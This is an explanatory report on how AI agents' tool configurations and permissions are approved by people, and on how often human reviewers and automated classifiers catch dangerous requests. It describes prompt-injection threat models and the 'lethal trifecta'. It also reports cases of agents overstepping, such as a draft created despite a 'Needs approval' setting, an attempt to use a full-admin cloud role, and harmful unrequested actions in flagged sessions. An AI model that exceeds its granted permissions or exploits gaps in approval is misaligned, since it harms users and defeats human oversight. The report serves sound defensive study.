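# How people approve AI agents' tools and permissions, and whether the approval format helps them notice risky capabilities

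## What does a reviewer approve when an AI agent is given tools?

An AI agent is a system that uses a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks by operating other software. People use agents to write and run code, handle email, fill in spreadsheets and search company records. Because agents can delete files or send messages, most products have a person approve some of what they may do. That person may be the end user, the developer who built the agent or an administrator in the user's organisation. Researchers in computer security and human–computer interaction study how products ask for these approvals and whether approvers notice dangerous requests.

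A language model by itself only produces text. It can list the steps of a task, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email by hand (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Tools let the model carry out such steps itself. A tool is ordinary software that the model can run by writing a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines agents as systems that combine language models with non-AI components to call and execute external tools.

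Many products get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program that offers tools under the standard is called an MCP server. The agent's application requests the server's list of tools and passes it to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a weather tool, whose entry in the list has a name, a one-line description and the input it needs, a location. The model calls the tool by writing its name and "New York", and the server looks up the weather and returns the temperature. The server may change its list later, and nothing in an entry proves that the description is true. The 2025 version of the standard told developers to regard tools as arbitrary code execution, meaning that a tool may do anything a program can do (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

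Agents can also use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of work, such as preparing a firm's monthly accounts. The instructions influence how the model uses its existing tools, and the agent can run the scripts if one of those tools runs programs.

Together, the tools, permissions and standing rules that an agent has before or during its work make up its tool configuration. A capability is something that a tool lets the agent do, and one tool may bring several. Suppose that a small firm wants an assistant to send an outside auditor the invoice totals every month. The configuration has six capabilities:

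- read the finance folder
- search the whole home directory (all of the user's personal files)
- write spreadsheets
- email any address, with attachments
- run Python, a general-purpose programming language
- read the calendar

The assistant needs the finance folder and probably the spreadsheets. It also needs email, but only to the auditor's address. The totals are easy to compute without Python, and the calendar matters only if the sending date varies. Searching the home directory and emailing anyone other than the auditor are excess capabilities, which the agent has but does not need for the task.

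### Before the work, during it, and for good

A person can accept a configuration before the agent starts. An end user does so when installing an MCP server or connecting a mail account, a developer when writing the agent's settings file, and an administrator when setting rules for a whole organisation. The information shown on screen at this point varies a good deal. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) sets minimum requirements for applications that install a server on the user's own machine with one click. The application must show the exact, untruncated command it will run, including all arguments, alongside a warning of possible danger, and wait for the user's explicit approval. It does not have to list the tools the server will offer, so a user could read the whole dialog carefully and still not learn that the assistant will be able to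 search the home directory.

That acceptance often means more than the screen suggests. Most applications treat a server as trusted once the user installs it, according to a March 2026 blog post from the project behind the standard (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers can attach hints to a tool, such as that it only reads data or that it may destroy some, but the post reported that no application showed these hints in its approval prompts.

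A standing grant is a permission that stays in force, so later uses raise no prompt. The end user usually gives it in the middle of other work, by choosing "always allow" when "allow" would have been enough. In *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, Dhaval_Shewale, a user of the code editor Cursor, described two buttons, one for approving only the current call and one for approving the tool permanently in every chat. The user wanted a third that would approve the tool for the current chat only. In the auditor example, a person who sees a correct email to the auditor and picks the permanent option has also approved next month's email, whoever it is sent to.

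In runtime approval, the reviewer decides on a single action just before the agent takes it. The reviewer can in principle see details such as the recipient and the attached file, whereas the configuration had only "email any address". Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that applications show a tool's inputs before the call and that a human always be able to refuse it. The standard leaves the design of the screen to each application.

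Often one person decides whether another will see a prompt. GitLab's *Agent tool governance*, the documentation for a beta feature on a platform for software projects, describes how the owner of a group of projects sets each tool to Always Allow, Always Ask or Always Deny. People in charge of a single project can make a setting stricter but not looser. The end user sees a prompt only for tools set to Always Ask. The prompt is a card with the tool's name, a description of the action, and buttons to approve or reject it. In GitLab's default table, tools that read run without a prompt, and tools that write or delete require the card (GitLab also writes, inconsistently, that a tool with no rule at any level runs without a prompt). Under a default of this kind, a search of the whole home directory would count as reading, so the user would never get the chance to refuse it.

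### How products design the runtime prompt

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) has the fullest inventory of these designs. It covers 59 academic papers, 21 agent products and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. Of the 21 products, 16 let someone configure the agent's scope (the files, tools and networks it can reach), 15 had runtime approval and 14 had written policy rules. These counts come from public documentation, so they cover the controls that products offer but not how users understand or use them.

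Wang and colleagues distinguish six design choices for runtime approval. Several of the options involve a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks the agent can access.

| Design choice | Options that Wang and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| What the user approves | a single command or call; a batch of related actions; a plan; a change to a file; a wider permission |
| Granularity | each command; each tool; each plan; the whole session; finer or coarser according to risk |
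| Trigger | every action; a step outside the sandbox; high estimated risk; a match with a list of dangerous patterns; the user's own rules; low confidence on the agent's part |
| Response options | allow or deny; allow and remember; approve, edit or reject; several levels of permission; approve with comments |
| Fatigue mitigation | remembered permissions; automatic approval inside the sandbox; screening by risk; one approval for a plan or a session; no prompts at all |
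| Information shown | a bare question; the raw command; the command with an explanation of its risk; a before-and-after view of a file; a plan; a summary with details on demand |

Wang and colleagues observe that the most informative displays, plans and before-and-after views, go with the rarer kinds of approval. The usual prompt is a single line of raw command text, and some products, including ChatGPT's connections to outside services, show little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks by default about each command and shows its exact text, which a programmer can judge but most other people cannot. Devin, another programming agent, asks users to approve a plan and later the finished code, so they make fewer but larger decisions.

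Measures against approval fatigue, the decline in attention to each request as requests accumulate, have side effects. The most common measure is to remember permissions, and each remembered permission expands what the agent may do without asking. Wang and colleagues found that in most products permissions can widen during a session but not narrow, and that hardly any product shows the user how far they have widened. Automatic approval inside a sandbox avoids this widening, and Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figure that it cut the number of prompts in Claude Code by 84%. But it is only as good as the sandbox's boundary, which somebody still has to configure beforehand.

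Wang and colleagues rate runtime approval as a strong guarantee that requires a lot of effort, because every sensitive action waits for consent. But waiting for consent only guarantees that somebody clicked. Whether the click stops a dangerous action depends on how well the person examined it, and their survey did not measure that.

### From the user's choice to the enforced rule

A person's approval has to become a rule that software can apply. Michael and Roesner examine how this happens in 21 permission systems proposed from 2024 to 2026, and divide the process into specification, derivation and enforcement. In the auditor example, the user might specify "email the totals to the auditor and nobody else". The system derives an internal rule from that sentence, perhaps a list of permitted recipients with one entry. It enforces the rule by checking that the recipient is on the list before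 any email is sent.

The proposals differ most in what the user has to provide. Six accept instructions in ordinary language, and five offer fixed options like a phone's "always", "once" and "never". Three use security labels that mark data as private or public, two have the user write structured rules, and one accepts program code. (One system counts twice because it takes both ordinary language and fixed options.) The other five need no input from the user and have a model predict the right permissions from the task. The software applies the user's specification exactly as given in only nine of the 21 proposals. In most of the others, the system translates or guesses what the user wants, so the user may approve a sentence that is enforced more broadly than they expect.

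Twelve of the 21 proposals enforce permissions with deterministic checks, which always return the same result for the same action. Three of these also have the user judge actions as they come up. Only six of the 21 clearly let a user change or revoke a permission after granting it.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026, granting each a few permissions, giving it tasks and then revoking the permissions. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that fell under a permission, and they found no way to approve anything in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, asked by default. Its users could switch on an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions instead of asking the user, but only for every tool in the session at once.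 Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, kept its access to a folder in old sessions, and the testers could not revoke that access from within the app.

The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the permission for creating drafts was set to "Needs approval", and the log of the tool call recorded that no approval was required. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. This is a mild case because a draft doesn't leave the mailbox, but a user who had read the settings carefully would still have wrongly expected to be asked first. Michael and Roesner caution that all five products are closed and change quickly, so these observations cover only a few weeks in 2026.

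Wang and colleagues claim that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That claim now has an exception, as Michael and Roesner point to an optional mode of Claude Code in which a model decides on all approvals.

### Measuring how well a reviewer discriminates

To test whether an approval format helps reviewers notice risky capabilities, researchers can show them a mix of dangerous and harmless requests and count the refusals. The catch rate is the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse, and the unsafe approval rate is the share they approve. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests they refuse.

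A catch rate means little without a false refusal rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous request. That reviewer also blocks every harmless request, so the auditor never receives any totals. The number of false refusals grows with the number of harmless requests. If 10 of 1,000 requests are dangerous, a reviewer with a catch rate of 80% and a false refusal rate of 20% stops 8 dangerous requests and blocks 198 harmless ones.

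Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies decisions under uncertainty, combines the two rates into one measure of discrimination:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The model assumes that each request gives the reviewer some impression of danger, and that the reviewer refuses any request whose impression exceeds a personal threshold. Dangerous requests give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from dangerous and safe requests overlap. If the two sets of impressions vary equally, d′ is the distance between their averages. When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell dangerous requests from safe ones.

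A reviewer who catches 80% with 20% false refusals has a d′ of about 1.7. So, very nearly, does one who catches 95% with 50% false refusals, and one who catches 50% with 5%. All three discriminate about equally well, and they differ in how suspicious they are. A new warning that moved people from 80% and 20% to 95% and 50% would look like a success on the catch rate alone, yet it would only have made them refuse more of everything. (At rates of exactly 0% or 100% z is infinite, and researchers have to adjust the figures slightly before they can use the formula.)

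When reviewers approve whole configurations, it is also hard to decide what counts as a request. Under bundled approval, one yes or no covers all six of the assistant's capabilities, so refusing the search of the home directory also removes access to the finance folder. Under itemised approval, the reviewer decides on each capability separately and can refuse the search but keep the folder. A fair comparison has to score both formats capability by capability, so that losing the folder counts as a false refusal.

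## Why is a risky capability hard to see in a tool configuration?

A careful reader could approve something dangerous in the auditor assistant's configuration, even though it has only six lines, all in plain words. A capability's name may suggest much less than the agent can do with it. Two capabilities that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. A capability may suit many jobs but not this one, and the reader will notice only by comparing it with the task. A line may also refer to a program that the reader has never opened. These problems arise whether the reader gives one answer for the whole configuration or a separate answer for each line.

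### Modest names for wide authority

A reviewer who approves "Run Python" so that the assistant can add up invoices also lets it open any file that the user can open, connect to the internet and start other programs, none of which is apparent from the name. Suppose the reviewer refuses the home directory search and the unrestricted email but approves Python. Unless a sandbox prevents it, the assistant can still write a short program that searches the home directory and uploads what it finds to a website, so the two refusals achieve very little.

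Users of programming agents often grant this kind of authority permanently. Claude Code runs commands through Bash, a program that carries out typed commands, and its users can write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. The rule `Bash(python:*)` allows any command that begins with "python", so the agent can run any Python program without asking. A user may write this rule only to stop prompts about one test script.

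Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in languages such as Python. Anthropic regards the two kinds of rule as essentially equivalent in practice. The post does not make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who had made a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who had made a rule had made a very broad one. Otherwise, about a quarter of active users had. Such rules were also becoming more common, by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

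The company made these counts itself and published them to argue for replacing prompts with an automated reviewer. But its software treats the rules the same way. When the automated reviewer is on, Claude Code ignores any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, because commands under that rule would otherwise skip the review.

In *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) looked for broad grants in published configurations. They collected 3,171 public GitHub repositories. Of these, 2,660 were setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as skills and MCP servers, and 511 were collections of skills. A program searched the files for fixed patterns, and a second program checked its findings against the same version of each repository. A language model judged the disputed cases. One of the researchers then reviewed the results by hand and agreed with 93.3%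 of the labels overall, but with only 70.7% of those the model had decided.

In 67 setups (2.5%), settings pre-approved any shell command or a program that can run almost anything. These were 12.6% of the 533 setups with a component that could hold such settings. Skills can also pre-approve tools, and 101 setups (3.8%) had a skill that did so broadly. In total, 165 setups (6.2%) had at least one of these two kinds of broad approval.

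This is far below Anthropic's figure, probably because the two studies counted different things. Rules that people make for themselves usually stay on their own machines, where a scan of public repositories cannot find them. The repositories were also not a random sample, because the search favoured projects that advertise their agent tools. Broad grants are not always mistakes, and the researchers could not tell which ones the owners wanted.

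Kapner and colleagues also misread one kind of rule in their scan. The command `find` searches for files, but one of its options runs another command on each file it finds. They therefore first counted rules that allow `find` with any options as allowing arbitrary commands. According to Claude Code's documentation, however, such a rule does not auto-approve the options that run other commands or delete files. Both of the team's programs contained this mistake, and correcting it removed 62 findings. To judge a rule of this kind, a reviewer has to know what the program can do and how the product interprets the rule, and few end users know either.

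### Combinations that no row displays

A risky capability can be hard to see in a tool configuration because the risk can come from a combination of capabilities. Searching all of a user's files is fairly safe if the results stay on the computer, and emailing any address is fairly safe if the agent has nothing private to send. An agent that can do both can find last year's tax return and send it to a stranger. The configuration may describe each capability accurately in its own row without showing this risk.

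A list of n capabilities contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the assistant's six capabilities make 15 pairs and twelve would make 66. When each capability has its own row and decision, the pairs have no rows, so the reviewer has to remember one row while reading the others. Most of the 15 pairs are harmless, such as the calendar with the spreadsheets. The task itself requires one pair that looks risky, the finance folder with email. This pair differs from the dangerous one only in how much the agent can read, and it is safe only if the agent can email nobody but the auditor.

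The user may also add the two capabilities in a pair on different days. If they connect a mail account in March and install a file-search server in May, each approval screen covers only what is new, so even a reviewer who reads both screens carefully never sees the two capabilities together.

Some dangers require a combination of three capabilities. An outsider who wants to misuse an honest agent must first get instructions to it, often by prompt injection, which means hiding text in something the agent will read in the hope that the model follows it as if the user had written it. In many calendar systems anyone can send an invitation containing such text, so the calendar matters even though it looked like the least important of the six capabilities. Together, the calendar, home directory and email form what security researchers call the lethal trifecta, which combines untrusted content,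 private data and a way to send data out. The number of possible groups of three rises from 20 with six capabilities to 220 with twelve.

*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such combinations occur in 6,309 skills from two online marketplaces, leaving out the most popular skills and those that nobody uses. Its main method was static capability profiling, which examines a skill's files without running them to list what they would let an agent do. A language model read every file in each package and named the capabilities it found evidence for. Half of the skills showed evidence of running shell commands, 35% of reading files, 31% of writing them, 31% of sending data over the network and 13% of reading credentials (passwords and access keys). Credential access and network access occurred together in 397 skills, and 628 had the full trifecta. These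 skills have the capabilities needed to leak data, but the profiling observed no actual leak.

Pandey and colleagues rated each risk finding about a skill separately from the skill as a whole. Only 2 individual findings were critical, but 749 skills were critical overall. A skill can be critical even when none of its findings is, because the overall score includes the combined reach of its capabilities and features such as autonomy and memory. A reviewer who checked the findings one at a time for a critical one would have approved nearly all 749 skills.

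Software can easily list the pairs, but deciding which ones matter is harder. Kapner and colleagues tried an experimental check for components that read credentials and lead to others that use the network. It flagged six repositories, and all were false alarms. In one, the check misclassified code that counts tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as code that reads access tokens. The other five sent a key to the service that had issued it, which is the normal use of a key. A risky pair is therefore a reason to look closer. Pandey and colleagues recommend using it that way, and the 397 and 628 skills they found are few enough for a marketplace to have people read them.

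### More than the task needs

An assistant that finds lost documents needs to search the whole home directory. The same capability is excessive in the auditor example only because the task there is to send invoice totals. A list of capabilities doesn't by itself show what the task requires, so to spot an excessive one, the reviewer has to know the task, work out its requirements and compare every capability with them.

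Agents also ask for too much access while they work. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to use a cloud role, a ready-made package of permissions, that gave full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer blocked it because the role did not match the request. To notice the mismatch, a human reviewer would have needed to know what the role included.

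*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting agent failures before, during and after a run, has the best data on how common unnecessary capabilities are. It includes 298 configurations from CrewAI, a framework in which developers give each agent a role and a list of tools. The researchers collected these from 105 public repositories and had two language models from different companies judge whether each capability was necessary. They counted a capability as excess only if both models judged it unnecessary. Of the 598 capabilities, 144 (24.1%) were excess, and 90 of the 298 configurations had at least one excess capability.

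The two models gave the same answer for 75.3% of the 598 capabilities. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at the level of chance and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.492, which is usually considered moderate. The models disagreed on about 148 capabilities, slightly more than the 144 that both called excess. If one model's vote had been enough, nearly half of the capabilities would have counted as excess. The 24.1% figure is best read as the result of a strict rule, and human reviewers might draw the line elsewhere. For the auditor's assistant, two reviewers would probably agree about the home directory but might well disagree about the calendar. Zhao and colleagues name human review as a next step.

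Zhao and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the excess. They scored each method by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged capabilities that really are excess) with recall (the share of excess capabilities that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A method that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.241, which gives an F1 of 0.388, and any useful method should beat that. A combination of five keyword rules reached 0.448. One rule compares the verbs in the task with the level of access granted, and another compares the subject of the task with that of the capability. Llama-3.3-70B, a language model that was not used in the labelling, reached 0.518, which is 0.130 better than flagging everything (95% interval 0.066 to 0.194). That is still poor, since a method that found half of the excess and was wrong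 in half of its flags would score about the same. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024 and newer models may well do better, but the labels are so uncertain that it would be hard to tell by how much.

The benchmark also covers five other sources of configurations, and some of the scores on them are misleadingly high. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.990 on one source, but every list in that source began with the one capability the task needed. A rule that kept the first item and flagged the rest therefore found all 510 excess capabilities without an error. Zhao and colleagues reported this flaw and attribute high scores on that source to how it was built.

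Using the same two-judge procedure, Zhao and colleagues found that 8.4% of capabilities were excess in workflows from n8n, an automation platform, compared with 48.5% in MCP servers. Most configurations in the benchmark are small, with a median of three capabilities, and a person could read one in a few seconds. But one MCP server has 622 capabilities, which make 193,131 pairs, and it accounts for 337 of the 1,457 excess capabilities in the MCP group.

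### Approved items whose contents are out of sight

Suppose the firm replaces "run Python" with "run monthly_totals.py". This permission is much narrower, but the reviewer now approves a file name. The script may do more than add up totals, and somebody may edit it after the approval. If the assistant can write to the script's folder, it could even change the script itself.

MCP servers often raise the same problem, because a configuration may name a package to download instead of a program already on the computer. A typical line is `npx -y @scope/server`, which fetches a package and starts it. The line has no version number, so it may start a different program next month. Users can't tell which version will run, even from a dialog that shows the full command, as Delimarsky requires. Kapner and colleagues found unpinned packages (those without a fixed version) in 260 setups, which is 9.8%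 of all setups and 24.5% of those that used MCP. In total, 409 setups (15.4%) had an unpinned package or at least one of the two kinds of broad grant.

Pinning the version keeps the line referring to the same release of the package, although that package may rely on others that need to be pinned separately. A pinned package also does not receive security fixes until somebody updates the version number.

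Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that declared a dependency on outside software, 2,830 left at least one dependency unpinned. For 75 skills, a dependency came from a type of web host that outsiders can sometimes take over. Much of what a skill does may also be in bundled scripts, which users will miss if they read only the main instructions. One group of skills included a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's configuration, but none of the skills' own files referred to the script, and test runs never triggered it.

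A skill's author can list tools that the skill may use without a prompt, but reviewers can't rely on this list to learn what the skill can do. Only 770 of the 6,061 skills with a readable header had one. In 457 of those 770 (59%), the list covered less than the files could do, and the format has no checkable term for reading credentials. The list removes prompts but doesn't restrict the skill, which can still use unlisted tools, subject to the agent's usual prompts. In 304 of the 770, the list included tools that the skill didn't need, which removes prompts for no benefit.

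### Risky capabilities in honest tools

Even a reviewer who could see every risky capability would not know which tools were malicious. Pandey and colleagues scored signs of harmful intent separately from exposure, their measure of how much damage a skill's capabilities could do. Their scanner flagged 338 of the 6,309 skills as suspicious or malicious. Of the 1,621 skills it rated as having high or critical exposure, it classified 1,306 as benign. To check for missed threats, reviewers read 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full and found no threats, so probably no more than about 2% of the benign verdicts were wrong.

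If a marketplace refused every skill with high or critical exposure, it would stop 315 of the 338 flagged skills (93%), but also 1,306 of the 5,971 benign ones (22%). About four out of five refusals would hit a skill with no sign of bad intent. The same scanner produced both ratings, so these figures probably overstate how well the rule works. Some of the refusals of benign skills may still be right, depending on the purpose of the review, because a prompt injection can exploit an honest skill that reads private files and sends data out. But if reviewers treat wide capabilities as proof of malice, most of the authors they accuse will be honest.

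The profiles are estimates. When the researchers scanned 89 skills again, 84% received the same verdict. Half of all the skills could apparently run shell commands, but the researchers saw only about one in twelve do so during a test session. Such a session exercises few of a skill's functions. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built and operates the scanner. No outside group has evaluated it, and the full scan results are not public.

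Pandey and colleagues suggest that an independent assessor could write a capability profile for users to see when they install a skill. Their made-up example is a skill that uploads a report. The profile lists running a script, reading the report, reading an access key and sending data to an outside service, with the evidence for each. A separate line advises the reviewer to consider the last two together. They have not built a system that produces such profiles or tested whether one would help people decide.

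## How often do reviewers catch a dangerous request?

Almost all the evidence concerns runtime approval, and most of it comes from people deciding whether a programming agent may run a command. In the largest experiment, reviewers refused about one in seven dangerous commands, while players of an online game refused about two in three. The two groups expected very different things, which probably explains much of the gap, and neither figure is a general catch rate.

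### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic reported the experiment in August 2026, in the post announcing automated review as the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts as they came up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

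The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They refused the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic's automated reviewer, a classifier, judged the same commands and blocked 937 of them (89%). Its rate did not fall in longer sessions. Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only the classifier or only the tester stopped, and the other cells follow by subtraction:

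| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5%. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. Adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The study did not test people who saw only commands that a classifier had already allowed, and they might behave differently.

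It is unclear how well the 13.6% figure applies to real work. The testers' own files were not at risk. Some testers may have noticed the command and approved it anyway because the environment was artificial, which the study counts as a miss. Others may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. The post describes them as professional testers, but the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them developers, so it is unclear how closely they resemble everyday Claude Code users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, and it published summary figures without the list of commands.

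The fall from 17% to 5% could reflect approval fatigue or differences between testers. Anthropic does not report assigning session length at random, and only testers who got through 50 prompts could see the dangerous command that late. These may have been people who clicked quickly from the start and would have missed the command at the fifth prompt too. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to randomize the command's position and make sure every tester reached it.

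The biggest gap is the missing false refusal rate, the share of harmless prompts that the testers refused. If they refused 13.6% of those too, their d′ was zero, meaning they couldn't tell dangerous prompts from harmless ones. They probably refused fewer, because people refuse only about 3% of all prompts in ordinary use. A 3% false refusal rate would give a d′ of −1.10 − (−1.88), or about 0.8, less than half that of a reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous prompts and refuses 20% of harmless ones. This is a rough guess, because the 3% comes from other people doing other work, but it would mean that the testers had some sense of which commands were dangerous and still approved most of them.

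The classifier's 89% is a limited result because the danger in these commands was plain from their text. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems. These cases can't supply a human catch rate, since some were collected because an employee had refused the action. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) examines commands whose text doesn't reveal the danger. It pairs each dangerous task with a harmless one that has the same request and command, and the only difference is the tool already present in the user's files. Automated reviewers that relied on the text blocked dangerous and safe commands alike. A person who sees only the command can't tell them apart either.

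### Approval rates in ordinary use

Anthropic reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier post. Anthropic didn't explain in either post how it calculated the figure, and the rise could just as easily come from new users or safer commands as from less careful reviewing. A high approval rate also doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of a programming agent's requests are harmless.

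The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single requests. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger, so the higher rate doesn't show that they notice danger better in a plan. For example, if the auditor's assistant proposes to build a database for the invoice totals, a user who wanted a spreadsheet will reject the plan, even if the same user would not have noticed the danger in a plan to search the home directory.

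Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems distinguish between rejecting a single action and rejecting a whole approach. People reviewing a plan are prompted to judge the approach, which people approving a single command usually aren't. To find out whether the format affects safety, researchers would have to show some people a dangerous action within a plan and others the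 same action in a single prompt, then compare how often each group refuses it.

Reviewers also can't catch dangerous requests that run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. If dangerous commands were equally common in all sessions, and reviewers caught 13.6% of them when prompts were on, the overall catch rate would be about 10%.

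Anthropic has one direct comparison of harm in real work. The company took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow such use of their data, and had a model grade how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had requested them. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of damage to a production system (one that customers or colleagues depend on), compared with 2.4% of sessions with the classifier. Seriously harmful actions therefore do get past manual approval, but these figures don't give a catch rate because they leave out how many harmful actions reviewers refused. Users also chose their own mode, and people who work on production systems may have chosen differently from everyone else.

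Developers' accounts of their own habits are consistent with these findings. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% said that they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%) and highest for connecting to the internet or to outside services (36%). Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% said they often approve at least one type of action this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful code review is therefore a poor guide to how closely someone reads permission prompts, and it can miss a command that deletes data or exposes a password, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

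Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. These figures are self-reported, and the sample was not designed to represent developers in general. They also don't measure how often developers approved something dangerous, since a developer may skim only requests that are nearly always safe.

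### A game in which a third of the commands are threats

A much larger set of decisions comes from a browser game, whose developer published the results in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The player acts as the human reviewer for a programming agent and approves or denies its commands against the clock. Approving a threat costs points, and so does blocking a safe command. Over more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed about one threat in three. Some kinds of threat were much easier to catch than others:

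| Kind of threat | Example | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the machine | adding a hidden scheduled job | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | contacting an unfamiliar service | 33.4% |
| Scope violations | displaying a file of cloud passwords | 35.0% |

Players missed scope violations three times as often as obvious destruction. Wiping the disk looks alarming whatever the task is, but displaying a file looks like ordinary work, so the reviewer has to notice which file it is and whether the task calls for it. Reviewers also have to check a tool configuration against the task to spot an excess capability.

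Players most often missed `npm run analyze`, which they approved 64.7% of the time. This command runs whatever script the project's files define as "analyze". In the game, the agent's log displayed the script directly above the prompt, including a part that sent data to an outside address. Players missed the three commands of this type 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other attacks that stole data or ran outside code. Showing the dangerous text on the screen was therefore not enough to stop many players from approving the command, at least when the prompt showed a familiar name and the player was in a hurry. The game's developer suspects that many players did not read the log closely.

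Players also blocked many safe commands. They refused 45% of the time when the agent wanted to clear out a folder of old build files, a routine task for programmers, and 59% of the time when it wanted to download packages from a company's internal server. These are among the worst cases, and scalex.dev does not give a false refusal rate for all safe commands together, so d′ can't be calculated here either. But the scores show how much of the success came from general suspicion. In 35.2% of cases the player caught every threat, but in only 20.8% did the player also block no more than one safe command in five. In 7% of cases the player approved every prompt.

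For some commands, the right answer is open to dispute. In 45.9% of cases, players approved a command that displays the user's command-line settings file. Many programmers keep access keys in that file, but many others keep nothing secret there, so the danger depends on the machine. Some of the "misses" in the game are therefore reasonable answers from people who had their own machines in mind.

The players' catch rate of about two thirds is far above the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but their conditions were far more favourable. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, whereas Anthropic's testers met one in a whole session. The players knew they were looking for threats and lost points for missing them. Time pressure would have worked against them, and it also makes their lapses towards the end of a game hard to interpret, because they may have been rushing to fit in more commands.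 Because the same players saw every kind of threat under the same conditions, the game is more useful for comparing kinds of threat than for predicting how many threats a developer would catch at work.

### When dangerous requests are rare

Suppose a company's developers answer 10,000 permission prompts, of which 10 are dangerous. This rate is invented, since nobody has published a reliable one, but it is probably closer to the rate in ordinary work than the game's one in three. The table compares five kinds of reviewer.

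| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Share of all prompts approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches 13.6%, with 3% false refusals | 1.4 | 300 | 97.0% |
| Catches 80%, with 3% false refusals | 8 | 300 | 96.9% |
| Catches 80%, with 20% false refusals | 8 | 1,998 | 79.9% |
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.9% |

A reviewer who catches 80% of dangerous requests stops nearly six times as many as one who catches 13.6%, but their overall approval rates differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The reviewer who makes no mistakes approves more requests than either. A company therefore can't tell a good reviewer from a poor one from approval rates alone, and the 93% and 97% approval rates reported for Claude Code are consistent with reviewers catching almost any share of dangerous requests.

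Most refusals are also wrong when dangerous requests are this rare. The reviewer with a 13.6% catch rate refuses about 220 requests for every dangerous one stopped. Even a reviewer with the classifier's 89% catch rate and the 0.4% false refusal rate that Anthropic measured on its own employees' traffic would block about 40 harmless requests along with 9 dangerous ones. A human reviewer who refuses a request will therefore usually delay the work without preventing any harm.

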